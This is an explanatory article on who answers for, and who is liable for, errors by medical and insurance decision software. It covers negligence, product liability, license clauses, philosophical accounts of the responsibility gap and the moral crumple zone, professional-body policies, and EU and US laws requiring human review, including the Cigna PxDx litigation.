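# Human accountability for computer-generated decisions, and who is liable when the software errs

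## The parties, the legal terms and an example

Human accountability for computer-generated decisions is the principle that a human being must answer for a decision that software proposed, such as a diagnosis, a drug dose or a refusal of insurance cover. That person must explain the decision and face the consequences if it was wrong. Many professional bodies endorse the principle and many laws enforce it. Software companies usually license their products on terms that also leave the decision to the human user and disclaim the company's responsibility for the result. When the software errs and someone gets hurt, a practical question is who pays. Medicine gives the clearest cases, since a licensed professional signs the decision and courts have long experience with medical error.

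### The four parties

The patient is the person who suffers the harm. In lending or hiring, this is the borrower or the applicant. The clinician is the doctor or other licensed professional who uses the software's output in treating the patient. The deployer is the hospital, insurer, agency or company that puts the software to use, and the developer is the company that makes and licenses it.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes developers from deployers in nearly the same way. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, and calls the developer a "provider". One organization can be both, as when a hospital builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name.

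For example, a scanner produces a set of images, and the hospital's network sends a copy to the software. The software computes a score for some finding, such as a tumor, and compares it with a threshold that the developer chose. A short line of text or a colored mark then appears beside the images on the clinician's screen. The clinician looks at the images, accepts or rejects the software's result, and signs a report. Another doctor, who may not know that software was involved, reads the report and decides whether to start treatment.

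By then, a single signed sentence reflects the developer's choice of training data, the hospital's choice of which scans to send and how many to assign per shift, and the clinician's own reading. The one signature hides how many people contributed. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, use an older term for this difficulty, "many hands". So many people contribute to the result that an outsider can hardly tell whose contribution caused the harm.

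### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use these three words interchangeably. The differences matter here because much of the dispute over medical software comes from people establishing one of the three and then assuming the other two.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. Philosophers disagree about its basis, but *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) identifies three conditions that most accounts share. The person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, they must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and they must have been free to act otherwise.

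Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to face consequences for it. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of it as a relation between an actor and a "forum" that is entitled to question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. For a doctor, the forum might be a licensing board, a hospital committee or the patient's family.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Cooper and colleagues call it "related but not identical" to accountability, which means coming forward to answer for the harm.

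A case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn shows how moral responsibility, liability and accountability can fall on different people. A programmer wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still there, and the patient was crushed. Gotterbarn argues that programmers have a moral responsibility to think of such contingencies even where no law requires it, so the programmer may be morally responsible without being liable. In a hypothetical extension of the case, a court orders the manufacturer to pay the patient's family, and a regulator summons the manufacturer's head of safety, who took the job after the accident. The company's owners lose money though they did nothing blameworthy. The head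 of safety has to explain the failure and may be punished for explaining it badly, despite not having caused it and owing the family nothing.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out another difference between liability and accountability. People looking for someone liable tend to stop once they find a person who can pay, and everyone else is excused. Holding one person accountable doesn't excuse the others, so the programmer, the technician and the manager can each owe a full explanation of the same accident.

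### Three legal routes to compensation

An injured person needs a legal ground to claim compensation. Three grounds matter for software, and they differ in who can sue whom and what the claimant has to prove. The rules below are mainly those of the United States, where most of this law varies by state.

**Negligence** is failure to take the care the law requires, causing harm. The injured person can sue anyone who owed them a duty of care, whether or not the two had a contract. A patient can therefore try a negligence claim against the clinician, the hospital, the developer, or all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, lists what the claimant ordinarily has to prove:

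- the defendant owed the claimant a duty;
- the defendant breached it;
- the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognizes;
- the breach caused the injury.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. A motorist's duty is to take reasonable care. A doctor has to meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same circumstances. An error alone doesn't prove a breach. If a competent radiologist could easily have missed the same thing, a radiologist who missed it was probably not negligent, even if the patient was badly harmed.

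A person who was not careless can also be liable for someone else's negligence. If an employee causes a crash while driving the company car on company business, the employer may have to pay. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, and patients usually rely on it to hold a hospital liable for the negligence of a clinician it employs. The rule is harder to apply when the doctor is an independent contractor, as many doctors in US hospitals are.

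Under **strict product liability**, the commercial seller of a product, typically its manufacturer, can be liable even if it took every precaution. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused an injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for this rule is that a business is often better able than an injured consumer to bear the loss or insure against it.

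US courts disagree about whether product liability law covers software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), many have confined product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, while some recent decisions have treated certain software, or certain functions of it, as a product. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

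The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. US law recognizes flaws in manufacture, in design, and in warnings or instructions, and a wrong answer from a statistical program may be none of these. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumor detector that its engineers have shown to be 94 percent accurate. When it misses a tumor, the engineers can reply that it is performing exactly as expected. That reply has some merit, but it would excuse every miss as long as the overall error rate stayed within the advertised one. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, studied 51 court decisions on physical injuries from software and found that claimants struggle when they can show that the software erred but not how and why.

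**Contract** allows the fewest people to sue, because generally only the parties to an agreement can enforce it. Here the agreement is the license between the developer and the hospital. The hospital has to prove that the developer made a promise and broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. It doesn't have to prove carelessness unless the promise was to be careful. The claim depends on the wording of the license, in which the developer can disclaim any promise of accuracy or cap what it will pay.

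The patient has not signed the license and normally can't sue under it. Warranty, a seller's promise about the quality of what it sells, is a partial exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* lists breach of warranty, negligence and strict liability among the claims an injured person may bring against a manufacturer. Some states extend a seller's warranty to people who did not buy the product.

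A contract can also shift a loss after another route to liability has assigned it to one party. One way is an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from claims brought by third parties. Mello and Guha suggest that a hospital could negotiate a license under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for misuse or poor installation. Such a license would determine who ultimately pays a patient's claim against the hospital, without changing the claim itself.

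### Assistive and autonomous software

The most useful thing to know about medical software when assigning liability is whether a human reviews the case before anything happens to the patient. Software is assistive if a human is supposed to review its output before anyone acts on it, as with a program that marks a suspicious spot for a radiologist. It is autonomous if the output takes effect without a human reviewing that case, as with an insulin pump that changes the dose by itself.

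The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* uses the words differently, sorting software mainly by the kind of output it produces. CPT is the set of codes with which US doctors bill for their services, and a panel revised the appendix in May 2026. "Assistive" software supplies relevant data but no score, classification or conclusion. "Augmentative" software produces a score or classification that a doctor can use. "Autonomous" software reaches an interpretation without a doctor's involvement, and it has three levels. At Level I, it makes a recommendation that a doctor has to accept or reject. At Level II, it goes ahead unless someone stops it in time, for instance after an alert. At Level III, it starts treatment automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

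A Level I program is thus autonomous for billing but assistive when the question is who reviewed the case. This mismatch could easily mislead, and it affects a growing number of products. There was one AI-classified code in 2021, and the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that 43 have been accepted since then.

The line between assistive and autonomous systems can also blur in use. In a lawsuit that the Congressional Research Service summarizes, members of a health plan allege that their insurer's algorithm let its physician reviewers deny claims in batches, with no meaningful review. That system is formally assistive because a physician signs each denial, but if the allegation is true, it was autonomous in practice.

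### An invented example: the missed bleed

The hospital, the people and the sums in this example are invented.

A hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year for software that reads CT scans of the head. A patient arrives with signs of a stroke. Before giving a drug that dissolves clots, the doctors must rule out bleeding in the brain, because the drug makes bleeding worse. The patient has a bleed, but the software reports none. The radiologist looks at the scan, sees nothing to contradict the software, and signs a report of no bleed. The patient receives the drug, the bleeding spreads, and the injury is permanent. The patient's losses, including care and lost earnings, come to $5 million.

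The license caps the developer's total liability to the hospital at the fees for the previous twelve months. It also has a clinical-judgment clause, under which the radiologist, not the software, makes the diagnosis.

The medical part of the example is realistic enough that researchers have put similar facts before mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on another in which the clot-dissolving drug then harmed the patient. In the second experiment, the radiologist missed a bleed that the software had flagged. In this example the software missed it too, which makes the radiologist look less careless and the software look worse.

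In principle, the patient can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. A negligence claim against the radiologist will succeed only if the patient shows that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, which is deliberately left open here. If the radiologist was negligent and is an employee, the hospital probably has to pay as well. The patient might also claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing or supervising the software. The patient can sue the developer for negligence or over a defective product. If the hospital ends up paying, it can seek reimbursement from the developer under the license.

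The cap limits that last claim. A hospital that paid the whole $5 million and then won its contract claim would recover $200,000, or 4 percent, and bear the other $4.8 million. The patient never agreed to the cap, so it does not by itself limit what the patient can claim from the developer. The clinical-judgment clause, however, can weaken a patient's claim even though the patient had no part in the contract. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha discuss, heart-screening software wrongly classed a young adult as normal and the patient died weeks later. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, in part because its license gave physicians the final decision.

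In the head-scan case, the radiologist's name is on the report, and by the usual principle the radiologist is accountable for it. The developer has disclaimed responsibility for the diagnosis and capped its liability to the hospital at one year's fees. If no claim succeeds, the patient bears the entire $5 million loss. Who should bear it instead, and does current law make them do so?

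## Why a human is said to have to answer for a computer's decision

The best-known statement of the principle is a page that people usually attribute to a 1979 IBM training course. Its first sentence is "A computer can never be held accountable", and its second is that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

The evidence for where the page came from is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects it. A Twitter user posted the image in February 2017 and said it came from internal training in 1979. Someone had found the page while going through their father's work documents, and a flood later destroyed the original. Jonty Wareing, who was also trying to trace it, wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times without finding it. The page may be genuine, since IBM's branch offices apparently produced material that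 never reached the archives. But nobody can now check its date, its author, or what kind of decision the author had in mind, so it is better treated as an argument than as evidence of IBM's policy.

### Does the argument work?

Written out in full, the argument needs a step that the page leaves out:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever or whatever makes a management decision must be able to answer for it.
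3. So a computer must never make a management decision.

The conclusion does follow from the two premises, so the argument fails only if one of them is false.

For now, it seems right that a computer cannot be held accountable. Software can print an explanation, but it has no money, license or freedom to lose. Its owner can retrain or delete it, which is closer to repair than to punishment. Courts regularly fine companies, which aren't human either, but a fine costs a company's shareholders money and its managers may lose their jobs, and those people can change how the company behaves. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots legal persons, responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea, and people would still have had to provide the money for any compensation.

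Perhaps somebody must answer for every important decision, but it doesn't have to be whoever made it. A bank that lets software approve small loans can be accountable for all of them, even if no employee reads the applications. A regulator can question the bank's managers and fine the bank. An employer can be liable for an employee's careless driving without having watched the drive. If something goes wrong when an insulin pump changes doses while the patient sleeps, the patient can still question the manufacturer and the prescribing doctor.

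The argument supports a narrower rule than the IBM rule: no organization should hand a decision to software unless some person or organization will answer for the result. Having a human review each case is one way to comply, but it isn't the only way or a sure one. In the missed-bleed example, the radiologist signed the report, so a human made the decision and nobody broke the IBM rule, even if the radiologist did little more than agree with the software.

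The philosopher James Moor reached a different answer to the same question in "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?", also from 1979. He thought it depended mostly on whether the computer was more competent than the people it would replace, which has to be settled by evidence. He made an exception for basic goals and values, which he thought people should always choose. On this view, a computer could decide whether a scan shows a bleed if it was good enough at it, but people should decide whether a patient should accept some risk of death for a better chance of walking again, because that choice depends on values. Another possible concern, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether turning decisions over to computers makes people less able to understand and fulfill their own responsibilities.

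### What accountability is for

Whether a human needs to review each case depends on what people want from accountability. One thing they want is sanctions, and a licensing board can suspend a doctor but not a program. People who have suffered serious harm often want someone punished as well as compensation. The philosopher John Danaher predicts in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016) that when robots cause the harm, there will often be nobody who deserves punishment. But punishing a clinician makes sense only if the clinician did something wrong. If the real mistake was a manager's decision to install untested software and double the number of scans per shift, the manager should be sanctioned instead.

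Patients also want an explanation. A developer might truthfully say that its software misses 5 bleeds in every 100, but that rate doesn't explain what happened with a particular patient's scan. A clinician who studied the images can describe what they saw and why it looked harmless. Only someone who looked at the case can give that explanation at the time, which is probably the best argument for reviewing individual cases. It works only if the clinician formed their own view, because a clinician who deferred to the software can only report its answer.

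Redress, meaning correcting a wrong decision and paying for the loss, is a weaker reason for a human to review decisions beforehand. An insurer could let software refuse a claim and have a doctor reconsider it on appeal. That could be tolerable for a bill, but less so for a treatment the patient needs this week, and an appeal is useless once a drug has made a bleed worse. The case for checking beforehand therefore gets stronger as the harm gets harder to undo. Payment depends on finding someone liable who has money or insurance, not on prior review, and a hospital or developer usually has more than an individual clinician.

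The last common reason is that people take more care when they expect to answer for mistakes, which is true of everyone who could have prevented the mistake. Suppose that 300 hospitals use the head-scan software and it misses 5 percent of bleeds. A radiologist who takes more care will catch some of those misses at one hospital. A developer who retrains the software to miss only 4 percent prevents a fifth of the misses at all 300. If radiologists bear all the liability, the developer has less reason to pay for the retraining. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For medical software, that could be the clinician in one case and the developer in another.

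None of these reasons shows that the clinician alone should answer for the computer's decision. Two of them, the ones about explanation and irreversible cases, do support having a clinician review it first.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum worried in 1996 that computers were making it harder to hold anyone responsible, and she identified four barriers to accountability. All four still apply to medical software.

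Nissenbaum illustrated the "many hands" problem, in which everyone involved can blame somebody else, with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also reused code from an earlier model and removed the hardware safety locks that had protected patients on that model. Hospital staff had grown used to cryptic error messages that they could dismiss with a keystroke.

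Another barrier to accountability is the attitude that bugs are inevitable. Nissenbaum accepted that complex software will always contain some errors. But when people treat every error as unavoidable, nobody answers for the ones that better design or testing would have prevented. Statistical software makes this excuse more plausible than it was in 1996, as the tumor detector with the advertised error rate showed.

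Blaming the computer is the barrier closest to the worry on the IBM page. For example, a clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, and the conversation ends there. The statement may be correct, since the computer was part of the cause, but it doesn't identify anyone who can explain the mistake or do something about it.

Nissenbaum called the remaining barrier "ownership without liability." Software companies claimed strong property rights in their programs while using license terms to deny responsibility for what the programs did. Unlike with many hands, everyone knows which company owns the software. Nissenbaum was writing about the licenses of the 1990s, often printed on the packaging of boxed software, but the description fits the hospital's license in the missed-bleed example quite well. That license mainly adds the clinical-judgment clause, which names the person who will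 answer in the company's place.

Her proposals included a clear standard of care for people who build software, and strict liability for defective software that consumers buy or that greatly affects people's lives. Strict liability would get around the fourth barrier because it doesn't depend on carelessness or on the terms of the license.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum assumed that accountable people exist and that bad habits and bad rules let them escape. Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), which is that for some machines there is no such person. The argument goes roughly like this:

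1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behavior.
2. Some machines learn from experience, so their behavior depends on data that nobody chose in detail and on internal states that nobody can read.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do.
4. So neither is responsible when it causes harm.

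Society then has to choose between giving up these machines and accepting harms for which no one is responsible.

How far this applies to medical software depends on what "predict" means. Many products don't learn from patients after sale, because the developer freezes the model, tests that version and sells it. Nobody can predict which bleed it will miss, but the developer knows it will miss some, and can estimate how many and in which kinds of patients. People are often responsible for harm when they knew that much about the risk. For example, a driver who runs red lights is responsible for hitting someone, even though they couldn't predict whom. The gap is more plausible when careful testing would not have revealed that kind of failure, or when the software changes after installation and no one is checking it.

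Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Replying in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard distinguishes several forms of responsibility. We may blame someone for what an action shows about their character, ask for their reasons, or make them face consequences, and each has different conditions. Even if nobody deserves blame for a missed bleed, the developer can still owe an explanation of how the software missed it. Matthias's argument about prediction doesn't show that every form of responsibility fails at once, as it would need to do to establish a gap.

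Deborah Johnson, in "Technology with No Human Responsibility?" (2015), adds that machines don't create responsibility gaps by themselves, because people decide how to build them, whether to release them, and who has to answer for them. A company that releases software it can't predict can answer for the decision to release it. This seems right to me for accountability and liability. A legislature can make a developer pay for unforeseeable harm, and strict product liability already comes close to this. But a law can't make the developer blameworthy, so a gap in moral blame may remain. An injured patient may care a great deal about that gap, but it isn't a reason to leave them without compensation.

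### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven treated the problem as one of design. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where few of the many people who wanted such control could define it. Their 2018 paper, "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems", proposes two conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. In the head-scan case, the doctors use the scan to rule out bleeding before they give a dangerous drug. A developer might have set the software's threshold high to avoid false alarms in routine screening. The software would then work as designed but fail to track the doctors' reason for the scan.

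The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognize that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A radiologist who never learned the software's miss rate does not meet the first requirement. An engineer who knows the miss rate but believes the license makes the radiologist alone responsible for every diagnosis does not meet the second. If no one else meets both, the system fails the condition even though the radiologist signed the report.

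Both conditions can be met without a human reviewing each case, and having a reviewer doesn't guarantee that either is met. This account is therefore more demanding than the IBM rule in some ways and less in others. Its weakness is that both conditions can be met to different degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how much understanding is enough, which a hospital or court would need to know.

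### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would take the blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks it more likely that the wrong person will. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, because blame falls on a human who had little control over what happened.

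One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, flying by hand with confusing readings, put the plane into a stall. They made serious errors, but automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and the crew had to take over when doing so was hardest. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots.

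The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear-cut example. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some control, and had been looking at a phone. Still, Uber had designed a job of watching a car drive itself for hours, and inattention is a predictable result.

A clinician who reviews software output may be in a similar position. The clinical-judgment clause assigns the decision to the radiologist, but the radiologist doesn't choose the threshold and may not choose the workload. Whether the radiologist is a crumple zone depends on how often a competent reviewer could catch the error, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

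### What professional bodies say

Medical organizations mostly hold the physician accountable. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, stated in its 2024 guidance on AI that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to give a rationale for following them.

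Also in 2024, the American College of Physicians said AI should not replace physicians' decision-making, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024). The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, calls for a physician in the loop in its statement on "artificial and augmented intelligence". Many doctors' groups prefer the word "augmented" because it presents the software as an aid to a doctor.

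In June 2026, the House of Delegates, the policymaking body of the American Medical Association (AMA), adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. According to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the delegates told the AMA's leaders to seek laws under which AI tools work at the direction of the treating physician, and asked for a study of licensing autonomous AI. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the AMA also opposes insurers using "autonomous or semiautonomous AI systems" as substitutes for physician review of coverage.

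In August 2026 the doctor and health policy scholar Zeke Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, or soon will, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports both their argument and the reply of the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine. The AMA represents doctors, whose income is at stake, which is a reason to check its arguments but not to dismiss them. If Emanuel and colleagues are right, human review does not make care safer for some tasks. Patients would still need an explanation and compensation when the software got it wrong, and someone other than a reviewing clinician would have to provide them.

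By October the AMA had a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework requires evidence before such software is given clinical authority. This sounds closer to Moor than to the IBM page, since the software's authority depends on how well it performs.

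In March a section of the AMA drafted a resolution seeking model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". In November 2026 the AMA took the position that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which it said drew a clear line between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine.

Requiring a licensed human to answer for a computer's decision makes sense if a license is meant to give a board some hold over the person who has it. A board can end a doctor's career by revoking the license, and software has no career. But revoking a program's license would take it off the market and cost its developer money, so licensing software could be a way to regulate the developer, even if nobody can hold the computer itself accountable.

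The AMA's insistence that the physician makes the final decision also resembles the developers' clinical-judgment clauses. Doctors want that rule to keep authority over care, while developers want it to avoid liability. The AMA doesn't accept that leaving authority with doctors has to free developers from liability, and has proposed a separate framework for clinical AI liability.

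## Laws that require a human to make or review the decision

Professional bodies can only urge doctors and insurers to keep a human in charge of a decision. Legislatures and regulators can require it, and several have done so in the European Union and the United States. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Law | Who has to review | At what point | Sanction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
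| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the deployer assigns, with the necessary competence, training and authority | While a high-risk system is in use, but not necessarily in every case | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A human who can change the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards if the person affected asks | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | May 2018 |
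| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Before a health plan denies, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | Administrative penalties; a willful violation is a crime | January 2025 |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Federal fines, a freeze on enrollment or loss of the contract | January 2024 for the newer coverage rules |
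| Illinois therapy law | A licensed therapist | Before a client receives an AI-written recommendation or treatment plan | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner who uses the AI | When reviewing records that the AI created; no deadline | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation | September 2025 |
| US rule 45 CFR 92.210 | No individual reviewer; the organization checks its tools | Continuously | Loss of federal funding | May 2025 for the checking duties |

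### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable overseers and support them.

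Neither article requires a person to approve every output, and the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each case. The closest thing to a fixed rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. For other systems, the right amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system operates.

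In the missed-bleed example, the developer would have to tell the hospital what kinds of bleed the software tends to miss. The hospital would have to assign the review to someone with the power to overrule the software. It is less clear whether the hospital could assign it to a radiologist who has 30 seconds per scan, because the Act doesn't define "support."

These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act this year. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, hiring and health insurance pricing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates. The EU delayed them partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards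 that developers would use to show compliance.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the human oversight duties unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time.

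The later date would probably apply to the head-scan software, since EU law treats such software as a medical device. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, which could mean that Articles 14 and 26 never apply directly to the software.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan does. An organization can still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. These exceptions are narrower for health data. Where the organization relies on a contract or consent,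 the person can give their side, contest the result, and ask for a human to intervene. Human review may therefore come only after someone complains.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might try to avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

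In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a related case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it supplied the score but the bank made the decision.

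The court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score almost always led to a refusal. The court reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's final step counted. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a formula it had never seen.

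The SCHUFA ruling is nearly the reverse of a clinical-judgment clause. Under the ruling, the duty depends on what determined the outcome rather than on who signed last, so it can fall on the company that calculated the score.

The scope of the ruling is unclear. It concerned a credit contract, and the court didn't specify how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly." A court might also decide that a scan result is evidence for a treatment decision rather than a decision itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to automate decisions they need for a contract.

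### The American rules

The US rules are narrower, and most of them name a particular kind of licensed professional. California's SB 1120 covers health plans and insurers that decide whether care is medically necessary. They may use software to help, but the software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software also can't rely only on data about groups of patients. SB 1120 is one of the few laws to specify what the reviewer must consider, which makes a cursory approval harder to defend.

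SB 1120 leaves out many patients, however. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that big employers fund themselves. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people.

A Medicare Advantage insurer that expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary must first have the request reviewed by a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in that kind of care. Since January 2024, the insurer has also had to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that, under this rule, an insurer can use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

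Illinois law is stricter for therapy. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered in the state through AI. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some supporting tasks, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it writes. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, even if they review its messages.

The Texas statute is looser. A practitioner acting within the scope of their license may use AI for diagnosis if they tell the patient and review the records the AI creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The radiologist in the missed-bleed example could probably comply by disclosing the software and checking its line of text before signing. The statute doesn't require a radiologist to read the images before seeing the software's answer, though that would be a better check.

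The federal rule on patient care decision support tools, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits organizations that receive federal health funds, such as hospitals and insurers, from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Placing this duty on organizations is suited to errors that case-by-case review tends to miss. For example, a hospital that compares thousands of results can see that its software misses more bleeds in women than in men, which a radiologist can't see from one scan.

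### How review becomes nominal

A reviewer can have the right license and the formal power to say no, and still have no effect on decisions. Lawsuits against two large American insurers describe how this might happen. Both lawsuits are still in progress, and most of what follows is allegation.

The case against Cigna concerns how quickly its doctors review claims. According to the complaint, a system called PxDx compares claims with preset criteria and lets Cigna's doctors reject the ones that don't match, in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening a patient's file. The best-known figures come from the news organization ProPublica, which cited internal documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica reported that over two months Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way, at an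 average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

That denial matters because some laws apply only to AI, and a program that matches codes against a list may not count as AI. SB 1120 avoids most of this problem by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool."

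Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that the promise, plainly read, is not kept if software decides and a medical director merely "pushes the button."

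At that stage a judge generally assumes that the complaint is true, so Drozd interpreted the promise without finding that Cigna had broken it. The 1.2-second figure remains an allegation. Cigna won on the one factual question that Drozd did settle, because it produced evidence that the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

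Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the care. The surviving claims, Courthouse News reported, were for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The unfair competition claim relies partly on an older California rule that only a licensed and competent professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

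Two named plaintiffs remain. In August 2026 the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' brief asking to represent a wider class. It also records that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and faces a parallel class action in Connecticut.

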